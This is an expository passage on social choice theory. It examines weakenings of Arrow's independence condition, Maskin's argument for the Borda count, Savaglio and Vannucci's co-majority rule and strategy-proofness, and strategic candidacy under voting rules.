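The Pareto rule satisfies P-independence. In profile 1 of the example, x blocks z, although y doesn't. Duddy and Piggins prove that the Pareto rule is the only rule that satisfies P-independence and a stronger Pareto condition, treats voters equally, and never separates two alternatives when everyone is indifferent between them. But the rule often decides very little, as in the earlier three-voter cycle.

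If a rule must always pick exactly one winner, the three conditions in the table are equivalent, so weakening independence in this way has no effect.

### Letting a third alternative count

Another approach keeps the group ranking and relaxes IIA, because a voter's opinion of z may be relevant to how the group ranks x and y when the voter places z between them. The conditions in this family differ in which ballot information can affect the group's ranking of x and y. For simplicity, we assume that ballots contain no ties.

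Hansson's (1973) strong positionalist independence requires the group order of x and y to be the same in two profiles if each voter orders x and y the same way in both and has the same alternatives between them. According to Vannucci, Hansson proposed it without reference to manipulation. Maskin (2020), in *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition*, arrived at the same condition by a different route and called it modified IIA.

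Under Donald Saari's intensity form of IIA, the group's ordering of x and y must stay the same if every voter keeps them in the same order with the same number of alternatives between them, whichever alternatives those are. This is stronger than Hansson's condition because it applies to more pairs of profiles. Vannucci suggests that Saari's condition formalises the political scientist Robert Dahl's 1956 argument that voting should reflect how strongly people feel, a concern unrelated to lying or agendas. Maskin also switched to counting alternatives in the later *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, so his later version of modified IIA is the same as Saari's condition when there are no ties.

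Huang's weak independence, published in 2014, compares the same profiles as Arrow's condition but requires less of the group ranking. If each voter orders x and y the same way in two profiles, and the group strictly prefers x to y in one, it must rank x at least as high as y in the other. Changes in how voters rank other alternatives may therefore turn a strict group preference into a tie but may not reverse it. Vannucci reports that Huang wanted to avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem and did not consider either kind of manipulation.

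An extended version of one of Maskin's examples shows how the conditions differ. Of its 100 voters, only the 45 in the first row ever change their ballots.

| | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 voters | x, z, y, w | x, w, y, z | x, y, z, w |
| 55 voters | y, x, z, w | y, x, z, w | y, x, z, w |

Suppose a rule ranks x above y in profile 1. Every voter keeps the same order of x and y in profiles 2 and 3. On the 45 ballots, however, a different alternative is between x and y in profile 2, and no alternative is between them in profile 3.

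| Condition | Requirement in profile 2 | Requirement in profile 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's IIA | x above y | x above y |
| Saari, and Maskin's later version | x above y | None |
| Hansson, and Maskin's 2020 version | None | None |
| Huang | x above y, or a tie | x above y, or a tie |

The Borda count satisfies Hansson's and Saari's conditions because the difference between two alternatives' points on a ballot depends only on their order and the number of places between them. In profiles 1 and 2, x beats y by 245 points to 210. In profile 3, y gains a point on each of the 45 ballots and wins by 255 to 245. This reversal violates Arrow's condition and Huang's.

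A weighted version of the Borda count shows how Hansson's condition differs from Saari's. Each ballot gives an alternative ten points for each of x, y and z ranked below it, but only one point for w, a joke candidate. The gap between x's and y's points on a ballot therefore depends on which alternatives are ranked between them. In profile 1, x beats y by 1,550 to 1,200. In profile 2, where only w separates them on the 45 ballots, y wins by 1,605 to 1,550. Hansson's condition permits this reversal, but Saari's forbids it.

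Saari's condition also has a version for grades, which requires the group's order of x and y to stay the same whenever each voter's difference between their grades stays the same. Vannucci writes that majority judgment, the median grading described earlier, satisfies the intensity form, but this seems to be wrong for grades. Suppose three voters grade x at 5, 0 and 2, and y at 4, 3 and 2. The medians are 2 and 3, so y is ahead. If the third voter raises both grades from 2 to 5, no voter's difference changes, but the medians become 5 and 4, and x is ahead.

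Huang's condition allows a rule close to ordinary majority voting. Under this rule, x ranks at least as high as y if x beats or ties y in a pairwise majority vote, or if a chain of such results leads from x to y. Every majority cycle therefore becomes a tie in the ranking. If x ranks strictly above y, a majority must prefer x to y. In any other profile with the same votes on x and y, x still beats y, so y can at most tie with x in the ranking.

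This rule treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike. Under full IIA, only the global stalemate does so. The majority-based rule produces ties only in particular conflicts, but these ties can still override a unanimous preference. In the earlier committee of three voters and four policies, the majorities form a single cycle, so all four policies tie even though everyone prefers d to a. Huang accepts such stalemates and requires only that the group not rank y above x if everyone finds x at least as good as y.

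### Maskin's case for modified IIA

Maskin thinks IIA has one important function, preventing vote splitting. The relevant spoilers, in the sense defined earlier, are candidates who change the order of two others by moving from the bottom to the top of some ballots.

A candidate ranked first or last on a ballot is not between the other two. Modified IIA therefore requires the collective order of those two to stay the same when voters move the third candidate from first to last. Plurality and the single transferable vote both fail this test. In the Alaska figures, Peltola wins, but if the 31 voters who rank Palin first move her to last, Begich has 60 of the 100 first places and wins instead.

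Maskin objects to full IIA because it also discards evidence about intensity. Suppose an observer knows nothing about the alternatives, and so considers a voter equally likely to attach any three levels of utility to x, y and z in any order. If the levels are 10, 6 and 0, the gap between x and y is 10 when the voter ranks z between them, 4 when z is last and 6 when z is first. Whatever the levels are, the expected gap is larger when z is in the middle. Without more information, the observer can't tell whether ranking z first indicates a larger gap than ranking it last.

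Like Arrow, Maskin would not ask voters for utilities directly. An experimenter can test whether someone prefers x to y by offering them the choice, but no similar test exists for the strength of the preference. Voters would also have a reason to exaggerate that strength, even with only two alternatives.

Inferring strength of preference from rankings is least reliable when some alternatives are near-copies. If b′ is a copy of b with one pointless drawback, a ballot that ranks b, b′, a is no extra evidence of a wide gap between b and a. Maskin replies that a group usually adopts its voting rule before it knows what the alternatives will be, so it has no reason at that stage to treat any of them differently. But whoever later drafts the agenda does know the alternatives, and can add others with the rule in mind.

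The earlier nine-voter Borda example shows the danger. Suppose b′ is last on every ballot, five voters prefer a to b, and four prefer b to a. Then a beats b by 14 points to 13. If the four supporters of b move b′ up to second place, b wins by 13 to 10. By Maskin's definition b′ is not a spoiler, because it moved to the middle of those ballots, not the top. Modified IIA therefore protects against a chair who adds alternatives to split the vote, but not against one who adds copies that help the original under Borda.

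### Why modified IIA leads to the Borda count

Maskin proved that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies modified IIA and a few further conditions. The argument is simple if voters have only the three rankings from the majority cycle. Let p be the share of voters who rank x, y, z, let q be the share who rank y, z, x, and let r be the share who rank z, x, y.

1. The voters in p and r place x directly above y, while those in q place y above x with z in between. Modified IIA lets the group notice only this difference, so its order of x and y depends on q alone.

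2. If all three shares are equal, x and y must tie. As in the proof about the global stalemate, equal treatment of voters and alternatives would otherwise produce a cycle instead of a ranking.

3. If some voters now switch from y, z, x to x, y, z, then x rises relative to y on their ballots. Maskin assumes positive responsiveness, under which such a change breaks a tie in favour of x. So x is above y whenever q is less than one-third, and below it whenever q is more than one-third.

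The Borda count gives the same answer. x gets 2p + r points per voter and y gets p + 2q, so x leads by p + r − 2q = 1 − 3q. Under pairwise majority voting, the threshold for q would be one-half, and equal shares would produce the cycle.

To extend the result to all rankings, Maskin uses two more conditions, continuity and ranking consistency. Continuity requires a strict group preference to hold after any small enough change in the voters' shares. Ranking consistency requires that if several separate populations produce the same group ranking, without ties, its top alternative also comes top when they vote together. Almost every familiar rule satisfies both conditions, so modified IIA is what distinguishes Borda from the other familiar rules. In 2020 Maskin had instead required that votes "be counted linearly", which comes closer to assuming the conclusion.

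The additional conditions matter when there are only three candidates. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed rules for that case that satisfy modified IIA and other sensible criteria but are far from the Borda count. These rules must therefore violate at least one of Maskin's other assumptions.

Maskin's proof also assumes a continuum of voters, so that any share of voters is possible, and leaves open whether the result holds for a finite electorate. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, showed that it does if a new axiom replaces continuity. The axiom requires the rule not to be overly sensitive to small changes in voters' preferences. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) obtains a similar result for finitely many voters and at least four candidates.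 A mild form of positive responsiveness leaves only the Borda count and the rule that always declares a tie, and the Pareto principle then rules out the latter.

A voter can still gain by misreporting preferences under the Borda count. In the earlier example, a voter whose true ranking was x, y, z, w made x win by submitting x, z, w, y. This lie moved z and w between x and y, and modified IIA lets the group treat such a gap as evidence of intensity. Maskin reports that the Borda count remains the only possible rule if a modified form of strategy-proofness replaces modified IIA and positive responsiveness, but the Borda count is not fully strategy-proof. Savaglio and Vannucci connect strategy-proofness with a different weakening of IIA, M-independence, which concerns divisions of all the alternatives into an upper and a lower block instead of the distance between two of them.

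## Taking the agenda as given and designing for honest reports

Arrow wanted IIA to protect a group's decision from changes to the agenda, but imposing it led to a dictatorship. Savaglio and Vannucci suggest dividing the work, an approach they call "divide-and-conquer". A separate procedure, such as a constitution or a parliament's standing orders, settles which alternatives are on the agenda. The designer of the voting rule then takes that agenda as given and only has to prevent misreporting. In the schools example, the voting rule would only have to make it safe for members to rank the three policies honestly.

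The voting rule therefore no longer needs IIA. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any reasonable rule that picks a single winner sometimes rewards lying. Savaglio and Vannucci avoid the theorem by making the outcome a whole ranking and assuming that voters compare rankings in a particular way. A large class of rules is then strategy-proof, including some that treat all voters alike.

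### Rankings as outcomes

A voter who might lie to change a group ranking must prefer some group rankings to others. The voter presumably likes their own ranking best, but it is less obvious which of two other rankings they would prefer.

Savaglio and Vannucci compare rankings by dividing the alternatives into an upper and a lower block. A ranking respects a division if it places everything in the upper block strictly above everything in the lower one. If x/yz denotes the division with x in the upper block and y and z in the lower, then the ranking x, y, z respects x/yz and xy/z. A ranking with x first and the other two tied respects only x/yz, and a complete tie respects none. A ranking is fully determined by the divisions it respects.

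A ranking lies between two others if it respects every division that both of them respect and no division that neither respects. For example, the ranking that ties x and y above z lies between x, y, z and y, x, z, because the only division it respects, xy/z, is also the only one those two have in common. A complete tie lies between any two rankings that have no division in common.

A voter has single-peaked preferences over rankings if one ranking is best for them and they never prefer another ranking to one that lies between it and the best. The definition is the same as for budgets on a line, except that "between" has a new meaning.

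Voter 3 in the three-voter cycle has the true ranking z, x, y. This ranking respects z/xy and xz/y, so it shares no division with the ranking that puts x above a tie of y and z. The complete tie lies between these two rankings, so single-peakedness implies that voter 3 finds it at least as good as the ranking with x on top. Single-peakedness doesn't determine whether voter 3 prefers x, z, y to z, y, x, because neither lies between the other and voter 3's own ranking.

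### M-independence and strategy-proofness

Under M-independence, whether the group ranking respects a division depends only on which voters' rankings respect it. M stands for "meet-irreducible", the algebraic term for rankings with exactly two levels. Bernard Monjardet introduced the condition in 1990 as a counterpart of IIA. Vannucci notes that Monjardet was not concerned with manipulation.

A rule is monotonically M-independent if, in addition, a division that passes still passes when it gains supporters. Such a rule amounts to a separate yes-or-no vote on every division, each with its own list of winning coalitions.

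Savaglio and Vannucci prove that a social welfare function is strategy-proof for voters with single-peaked preferences over rankings if and only if it is monotonically M-independent. Their theorem covers a wider family of structures, called median join-semilattices, but the argument for rankings is short. Let R be a voter's true ranking, H the group ranking if the voter is honest, and L the group ranking if the voter lies.

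1. Suppose the rule is monotonically M-independent. If both R and L respect a division, the honest ballot supports it, so it has at least as many supporters as it had when it passed under the lie. It therefore passes, and H respects it. If neither R nor L respects a division, the honest ballot doesn't support it. If it passed anyway, it would also pass under the lie, so H doesn't respect it. Hence H lies between R and L, and the voter finds H at least as good as L.

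2. Now suppose instead that the rule is strategy-proof. Again H must lie between R and L. If it didn't, consider a voter who likes R best, ties all other rankings between R and L for second place, and puts everything else last. These preferences are single-peaked, and this voter would gain by lying.

3. Suppose one voter changes their ballot from R to R′, and the group ranking changes from H to H′. By step 2, applied to each ballot in turn, H lies between R and H′, and H′ lies between R′ and H. Take a division that H respects and from which the voter has not withdrawn support. If R′ respects it, then both R′ and H do, so H′ must as well. If neither R nor R′ respects it, H′ must still respect it, since otherwise H would respect a division that neither R nor H′ does. The division passes in either case. Changing the ballots one at a time extends this to all voters, so the rule is monotonically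 M-independent.

M-independence allows far more usable rules than IIA, and Vannucci describes it as a drastic relaxation of IIA. Strictly speaking, it isn't a relaxation, because IIA doesn't imply it. For example, a rule that always reverses voter 1's ranking satisfies IIA. If voter 1 switches from y, z, x to y, x, z, the group ranking switches from x, z, y to z, x, y. The group ranking stops respecting x/yz, although voter 1 supported that division on neither ballot, so the rule violates M-independence.

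### The co-majority rule

The most natural rule in this class is the co-majority rule, which builds the group ranking from the divisions that a majority of voters' rankings respect. The table shows its results for the three-voter cycle, first with honest ballots and then with voter 3 submitting x, z, y instead of z, x, y.

| Division | Supporters if all are honest | Supporters if voter 3 lies |
|---|---|---|
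| x/yz | 1 | 1 and 3 |
| xy/z | 1 | 1 |
| y/xz | 2 | 2 |
| yz/x | 2 | 2 |
| z/xy | 3 | None |
| xz/y | 3 | 3 |

With honest ballots, no division has two supporters, so the group ranking is a complete tie. The lie gives x/yz a majority, so the group ranks x above a tie between y and z. By the theorem, voter 3 is supposed to like the complete tie at least as much as this ranking.

The example also shows that the rule violates IIA. Voter 3 prefers x to y on both ballots, and no other voter's ballot changes. Yet the group ranking changes from a tie between x and y to x above y.

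Majorities for divisions can't form a cycle. Any two majorities have at least one voter in common, and that voter's ranking respects both divisions, so one upper block must contain the other, as {x, y} contains {x}. Since this holds for every two divisions that pass, all the upper blocks are nested and together form a ranking. Pairwise majorities can form a cycle because any two of the statements "x above y", "y above z" and "z above x" are compatible, even though all three together are not.

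The guarantee depends on the quota. If one supporter is enough to pass a division, all six divisions in the table pass with honest ballots, and no ranking can be consistent with both x/yz and yz/x. Savaglio and Vannucci therefore allow too much when they describe their class as if a designer could choose any winning coalitions, provided that larger coalitions also win. Vannucci makes the same mistake by requiring only that quotas be positive.

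The appendix to Savaglio and Vannucci's article gives the missing requirement, which Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe call the Intersection Property. For rankings, it requires any coalition that can pass a division to share a member with any coalition that can pass an incompatible one. If all divisions have the same quota, that quota must be more than half the voters. Quotas can also differ, as long as those of any two incompatible divisions add up to more than the number of voters. For example, two out of five voters could be enough to pass x/yz if y/xz, z/xy and yz/x each required at least four. A constitution might favour x in this way because x is the status quo.

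The theorem still holds after the correction, because it assumes a rule that produces a ranking for every profile, and any such rule meets the requirement.

Requiring a majority for each division produces many ties. Among the 216 profiles with three voters, three alternatives and no ties on the ballots, the co-majority rule gives a complete tie in the 12 majority cycles, a tie between two alternatives in another 72, and a strict ranking in only 132. The 72 partial ties are a loss because the majority's preferences in those profiles are consistent.

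### The link with Kemeny's rule

Savaglio and Vannucci show that, for an odd number of voters, the co-majority rule is what they call a Condorcet–Kemeny median rule, which picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from the voters' rankings. The distance between two rankings is the number of divisions that exactly one of them respects. It is also the smallest number of steps needed to turn one ranking into the other, when each step merges two neighbouring levels or splits one level into two.

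This is because each division adds to the total separately. Including a division in the group ranking adds one point for every voter whose ranking omits it, and omitting it adds one point for every voter whose ranking includes it. Following the majority on each division therefore gives the lowest total, and the majority's divisions always form a ranking.

The name "Kemeny" can mislead here, because Kemeny's rule usually counts disagreements about pairs. Suppose a reversed pair counts as two points, and a tie where the voter has a strict preference counts as one. The two distances then disagree about the three-voter cycle:

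| Group ranking | Total distance by pairs | Total distance by divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete tie | 9 | 6 |
| x, y, z | 8 | 8 |

Counting pairs favours x, y, z (or either of the other two voters' rankings) over a complete tie, whereas counting divisions favours the tie.

Vannucci cites results by Olivier Hudry and Yoshiko Wakabayashi that finding a median ranking is NP-complete or NP-hard, and advises anyone who wants to use these rules to consider the computational burden. But those results are about medians in the usual sense, based on counting pairs, and need not apply to the co-majority rule, which is easy to compute.

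The rule seems at first to need an enormous amount of information. With m alternatives, IIA involves m(m − 1) yes-or-no questions about each voter, of the form "is x at least as good as y?", while M-independence involves 2(2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1) questions, one for each division.

| Alternatives | Questions under IIA | Questions under M-independence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 14 |
| 10 | 90 | 1,022 |

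Voters don't have to answer these questions one by one, because a clerk can read all the answers from an ordinary ranking. A ranking of ten alternatives respects at most nine divisions, so the clerk only has to list the upper blocks on each ballot and count how often each appears. For 1,000 voters, the list has at most 9,000 entries. Publishing or checking the reasons for a result could still be awkward, since few people think of their preferences as hundreds of possible divisions.

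### Stalemates

The co-majority rule can produce stalemates, tying two alternatives although every voter strictly prefers one of them. Here is an example with three voters:

| Voter | Ranking | Upper blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, z, w | x, xy, xyz |
| 2 | z, x, y, w | z, xz, xyz |
| 3 | w, x, y, z | w, xw, xyw |

Only the block xyz appears twice, so the group ranks x, y and z equal, with w below them. Yet all three voters prefer x to y. For the group to place x above y, a majority of voters would have to share an upper block that contains x but not y. Each voter has such a block, but it is x for voter 1, xz for voter 2 and xw for voter 3.

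With three alternatives, an odd number of voters and no ties on the ballots, this can't happen. Anyone who prefers x to y ranks x first or y last, so if everyone prefers x to y, either a majority ranks x first or a majority ranks y last.

The rule violates the weak Pareto principle but satisfies what Vannucci calls the basic Pareto principle. If every voter finds x at least as good as y, the group never ranks y above x, because a division with y above x would have no supporters.

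Vannucci defends stalemates as "a sort of 'error message'" showing that there is severe conflict, such as a majority cycle, and that action is needed. A government might respond by improving the public's access to information or by redistributing resources. It might also use a carefully chosen order of votes to avoid an inefficient outcome.

That defence works better for the cycle than for this example. Here the pairwise majorities form the strict ranking x, y, z, w, with x the Condorcet winner. The voters disagree about where to rank z and w but not about x and y, so the message reports a conflict over x and y that doesn't exist.

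Another defence of the co-majority rule is that voters are assumed to have preferences over rankings, and no other ranking would suit all of them better. This is true if voters judge a ranking by the number of divisions on which it differs from their own, because the rule minimises the total of these differences across voters. But this makes the rule efficient only for voters who judge rankings that way.

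There is no simple repair either. If the group puts x above y but leaves z tied with both, the result is no longer transitive. Moving z above or below one of them requires a further reason. By the theorem, any repair that makes the rule violate M-independence also means it is no longer strategy-proof.

### Groups of voters who lie together

Strategy-proofness concerns misreporting by one voter at a time, and Vannucci deliberately leaves coalitions aside. On a line, a rule that no individual can manipulate is also safe from groups. Savaglio and Vannucci (2019) found that this equivalence typically fails in bounded distributive lattices, a family of structures more complex than a line, and proved a related impossibility result for nontrivial rules that treat voters alike. The set of all rankings isn't such a lattice, because no single ranking respects every division, so their results leave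 open whether the equivalence holds for rankings.

A small example answers it for the co-majority rule, at least if voters measure distance by divisions. Suppose five voters rank four alternatives:

- voter 1 puts x above a tie of the other three;
- voter 2 ties x and y above a tie of z and w;
- voter 3 ties x, y and z above w;
- voters 4 and 5 rank x, y, z, w.

Each of the divisions x/yzw, xy/zw and xyz/w has three supporters, so the group ranking is x, y, z, w. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each support only one of these divisions, so the group ranking is at distance two from each of their true rankings. If all three instead submit a complete tie, no division has more than two supporters, and the group ranking is a complete tie. All three gain, because a complete tie is at distance one from each of their true rankings.

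None of them could have gained alone, because each would have defeated only the one division they support. Together, each gives up that division in return for defeating the two they oppose, much as legislators trade votes on different bills.

### Do voters compare rankings this way?

Everything so far depends on single-peaked preferences over rankings, and the assumption is more peculiar than it looks. Suppose the committee uses the co-majority rule with these ballots:

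| | All honest | Voter 3 lies |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | x, y, z | x, y, z |
| Voter 2 | y, x, z | y, x, z |
| Voter 3 | z, x, y | x, z, y |
| Group | x and y tied, then z | x, y, z |

Voter 3 prefers x to y. The lie gets x ranked above y, and z comes last either way. The lie counts as manipulation under all three of Dokow and Falik's standards because it improves the outcome for voter 3 on one pair and worsens it on none.

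Under the theorem, the lie isn't a gain for voter 3, because the honest result lies between voter 3's own ranking and the false result. The false result respects x/yz and xy/z, neither of which voter 3 endorses, while the honest result, a tie between x and y, respects only xy/z. Single-peakedness therefore implies that voter 3 likes the honest result at least as much as the false one. Under the preferences Vannucci regards as most natural, voter 3 strictly prefers the honest result. With those preferences, one ranking is at least as good as another only if it lies between that other ranking and the voter's own.

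Uncertainty about the agenda does not make this more plausible. Suppose the group will choose the highest-ranked alternative that turns out to be available. If only x and z or only y and z are available, both group rankings lead to the same choice. If x and y are both available, the ranking based on voter 3's false report leads to x, while the ranking based on honest reports leaves them tied. So voter 3 has a reason to lie whatever the chances of each agenda.

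The assumption makes more sense if voters treat each division as a judgment about which alternatives are good and which are bad, an interpretation Vannucci also mentions. Voter 3 thinks z is the best alternative and so rejects the judgment that x alone is good. A voter who dislikes seeing the group endorse that judgment might prefer the group to omit it, even if that leaves x and y tied. A member of a prize jury that publishes a shortlist might think this way, but it seems an odd way to think about school funding.

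Other work on strategy-proof ranking rules assumes instead that voters want the group ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs of alternatives as possible. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) follows this recent practice, while noting that it is unclear how voters compare group rankings. For example, someone whose true ranking is a, b, c might or might not prefer b, a, c to c, a, b.

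Under this assumption, honest reporting is much harder to secure. Lederer considers rules that combine voters' rankings into a group ranking, with no ties allowed in either. No such rule can treat all voters alike, respect every unanimous preference and be strategy-proof if there are at least five alternatives and an even number of voters. The same holds with four alternatives if the number of voters is a multiple of four. A computer search established the smallest cases, and the theorem was verified with the proof checker Isabelle. Lederer's shortest proof of a base case still uses about 200 profiles.

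With up to three alternatives, Kemeny's rule with suitable tie-breaking is strategy-proof for voters who prefer collective rankings that order fewer pairs of alternatives differently from their own. In *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025) found "semi-dictator" rules that are also strategy-proof with more alternatives, but these rules don't treat voters alike. They also proved that no strategy-proof rule that treats voters alike always chooses one of the voters' rankings.

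Lederer's theorem doesn't cover the co-majority rule because the rule allows ties in the group ranking and doesn't always respect unanimity. But the rule is not strategy-proof for voters who count pairs either. In the example above, voter 3's lie leaves the two reversed pairs unchanged and turns a tie between x and y into the order voter 3 wants.

Lederer also measured how much a voter can gain by lying. The measure is the number of pairs of alternatives on which the group agrees with the voter after a lie, divided by the number after an honest ballot. With ten alternatives, the worst-case ratio is between 35 and 45 for Kemeny's rule and 8 for the Minimal Compromise rule, which orders the alternatives by the lowest place that any voter gives them.

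Walter Bossert and Yves Sprumont proposed a weaker standard in 2014. It forbids a lie only if the resulting group ranking is on a direct path from the liar's true ranking to the honest result. Each step on a direct path swaps two neighbouring alternatives, and no pair is swapped twice. Kemeny's rule meets this standard for any number of alternatives. The co-majority rule fails the standard's natural extension to rankings with ties, because voter 3's lie moves the group ranking directly towards voter 3's true ranking on x and y and changes nothing else. So Savaglio and Vannucci's result depends on voters comparing rankings division by division, as well as on their caring about the whole ranking.

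### Voters who care about the winner

Many voters care about which option wins, not about the whole ranking. A committee that ranks three school policies, for example, will normally adopt only one of them.

In this version of the original cycle, an equal lottery breaks ties for first place, and voter 3 values z at 1, x at 0.9 and y at 0. With honest ballots, all three alternatives tie, so voter 3's expected value is (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3, or about 0.63. Voter 3 can guarantee 0.9 by submitting x, z, y instead, which makes x the sole winner.

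Voters can still gain by lying when a fixed rule replaces the lottery. Suppose the alphabetically first alternative wins a tie. If everyone votes honestly, the winner is x, voter 2's last choice. By submitting z, y, x instead of y, z, x, voter 2 gives z/xy a majority and gets z, their second choice. With any fixed way of breaking ties, choosing the top of the co-majority ranking is a social choice function that has no dictator and lets every alternative win for some set of votes. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, someone can sometimes gain by lying.

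When only the winner matters and ties are broken alphabetically, a voter can manipulate the rule in 30 of the 216 profiles with three voters and three alternatives, or 13.9%. The figure is 36 profiles for plurality and 24 for sequential majority voting. So although the rule is strategy-proof in the sense of its theorem, it resists manipulation about as well as ordinary voting rules when a group uses it to choose a winner.

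Savaglio and Vannucci would probably reply that this objection is about a different problem. The outcome of a social welfare function is a ranking, so its strategy-proofness depends on people's preferences over rankings, which Vannucci calls "meta-preferences". Choosing a winner from the ranking adds a step and creates a different game form. Vannucci makes this distinction when discussing Maskin, whose concern about vote splitting is with the winner a ranking leads to, not the ranking itself. Vannucci also sees the group ranking as a statement of the general interest that can guide and assess public policy, which gives people a reason to care about the whole ranking.

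The reply is correct as a matter of definition, and it may be enough for a panel whose ranking is only advisory. It is weaker where a group ranking is most useful, which is when the group ranks all the alternatives and then adopts the highest-ranked one available. Voters who know this will judge a ranking by the choices it leads to. The school committee can fix the agenda in its standing orders, but that won't make voter 3 prefer a one-in-three chance of y to the certainty of x.

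## When participants shape the agenda themselves

Standing orders can fix a list of school policies, but when the alternatives are people, each decides whether to run and may care who wins. The divide-and-conquer approach needs someone to settle the agenda independently of the vote, which is hard when the candidates can foresee how the vote will go.

### Strategic candidacy

Suppose nine voters choose among three candidates by plurality.

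| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 3 | b | a | c |
| 2 | c | b | a |

If candidates a, b and c all run, a wins with four votes. If c withdraws, c's two supporters move to b, who beats a by five to four. So c will withdraw if c prefers b to a, which changes the winner without any voter lying or any chair changing the agenda.

*Strategic Candidacy Equilibria for Common Voting Rules* (Lang, Maudet and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from France. Before the 2017 presidential election, the centrist Bayrou withdrew and helped Macron reach the second round. The green candidate Jadot withdrew to help the socialist Hamon, who still did not reach the second round. In the 2024 legislative elections, strategic withdrawals kept more than 100 far-right candidates from being elected.

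Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, proved that changing the voting rule can't remove this incentive. Their theorem has these assumptions:

- There are at least three potential candidates, and none of them votes.
- Voters may have any ranking without ties. So may candidates, except that each ranks themselves first.
- Whichever candidates run, the rule picks exactly one of them, using only the voters' rankings of those who run.
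- Unanimity: if every voter ranks the same candidate first among those who run, that candidate wins.
- Candidate stability: when everyone runs, no candidate would prefer the result of withdrawing alone.

Any such rule has a dictator, a voter whose favourite wins whenever every candidate runs or only one stays out. Candidate stability is a modest demand, since it requires only that every candidate running be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no candidate gains by withdrawing alone.

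The original proof is long. *Candidate Stability and Nonbinary Social Choice* (Ehlers and Weymark, 2001) gives a shorter proof based on an extension of Arrow's theorem. The proof below uses that paper's argument for step 3 and then the hidden group ranking from the proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

1. A loser's withdrawal from the full field never changes the winner. Suppose c's withdrawal changed the winner from a to b. The rule ignores candidates' preferences, so the same would happen if c preferred b to a. But then c would gain by withdrawing.

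2. If voters move a losing candidate c up or down their ballots, either the winner stays the same or c wins. Suppose a won before the move. By step 1, a would also win without c. The ballots without c are the same after the move, so a would still win without c. If some third candidate won the full election after the move, step 1 would make that candidate win without c, which is a contradiction.

3. If every voter prefers a to b, b does not win. Suppose b did win. Move all the other candidates, one at a time, to the bottom of every ballot. By step 2 the winner is always b or one of the candidates moved so far. But every voter now ranks a first, so a must win.

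4. The rule contains a group ranking. Build it as in the earlier proof, by testing two candidates at a time in the top two places on every ballot. It again satisfies IIA and weak Pareto and has no cycles, so by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator, whose favourite always wins the full election. If one candidate is absent, imagine that candidate running but last on every ballot. By step 1, the winner is the same.

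Step 1 fails if candidates also vote, because changing candidate c's preferences then changes c's ballot. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton here assume the conclusion of step 1 and adjust the unanimity condition to ignore candidates' support for themselves. These conditions again imply a dictator, who can't be one of the candidates.

The stronger assumption is necessary. A 1998 draft of *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, by Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, describes a rule for three candidates who vote and a fourth voter who doesn't run. If two candidates run, the fourth voter picks the winner. If all three run, the fourth voter sets the order of votes and the candidates do the voting. If one candidate is the second choice of both others, that candidate wins, and neither of the others could get a better result by leaving. Otherwise the candidates' preferences form a cycle, and the fourth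 voter can use the order to elect their own favourite, whom they would also pick if another candidate left. Nobody gains by withdrawing and the fourth voter isn't a dictator, but the rule achieves this by giving that voter control of the agenda.

### When a Condorcet winner exists

Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton also show that no candidate gains by withdrawing if every possible profile has a Condorcet winner and the rule always elects it, a result that Brill and Conitzer (2015) take up in *Strategic Voting and Strategic Candidacy*. As shown earlier, only the Condorcet winner's own departure could change the result, and that candidate has no reason to leave. Lang and colleagues add that, for a given profile with a Condorcet winner, a set of candidates is an equilibrium under such a rule exactly when it includes that winner. From such a set, even a group of candidates can't gain by entering or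 leaving together.

In the nine-voter election, b is the Condorcet winner, so c had a reason to withdraw only because plurality elected a.

This protection depends on honest ballots. Take the schools committee when its members care only about spending, so that y is the Condorcet winner. As before, voter 3 can falsely report z, x, y, which creates a cycle and makes z win under the order x, y, z. Suppose x has a sponsor who prefers y to z and may withdraw x. If the sponsor does so, y beats z by two votes to one, and voter 3's lie achieves nothing. Whether the lie succeeds therefore depends on who can change the agenda after seeing the ballots. Someone who assumed a fixed agenda would conclude that the lie succeeds.

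### Equilibria among candidates

Candidates stop entering and leaving when they reach an equilibrium, where none of them would gain by changing their decision alone. The nine-voter election has equilibria that elect different people. If a and b run, b wins and c has no reason to enter. If a and c run, a wins by seven to two. Entering alone would not help b, because a wins the three-way race, and leaving alone would not help c, because a would then be unopposed. But b and c would both gain if b entered and c left at the same time.

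Lang and colleagues studied such games for common voting rules, assuming that voters are honest. Under plurality, an election with four potential candidates may have no equilibrium. They give an example with 13 voters in which some candidate always wants to enter or leave, whoever is running. Under the Borda count, four potential candidates always have an equilibrium, though it may not elect the candidate who would win if all four ran. With an odd number of voters, the Copeland rule, which elects the candidate with the most pairwise majority wins, always has an equilibrium that elects the same candidate as when everyone runs. Even then, several candidates may gain by changing their decisions about running together.

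They also connect candidacy with control by a chair through what they call consenting control, in which the chair can add or delete a candidate only with that candidate's agreement. Such a chair is powerless if no group of candidates would all gain by changing their decisions together. Other researchers have extended the 2001 theorem to rules that allow several winners and rules that use chance.

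Strategic entry can also undo the protection that far-sighted voters have under the amendment procedure. In the committee with four policies, all three voters prefer *d* to *a*, and *a* never wins when all four policies are on the agenda. The 1998 draft uses the same preferences to show that *a* can win if the four alternatives are candidates who choose whether to run.

Suppose the order is c, a, b, d, leaving out anyone who doesn't run. If a, b and c run, we work from the last alternative to the first as before. We keep b, keep a because it beats b, and drop c because it loses to b, so a wins. If d also runs, we keep d, drop b and a because they lose to d, and keep c because it beats d, so c wins.

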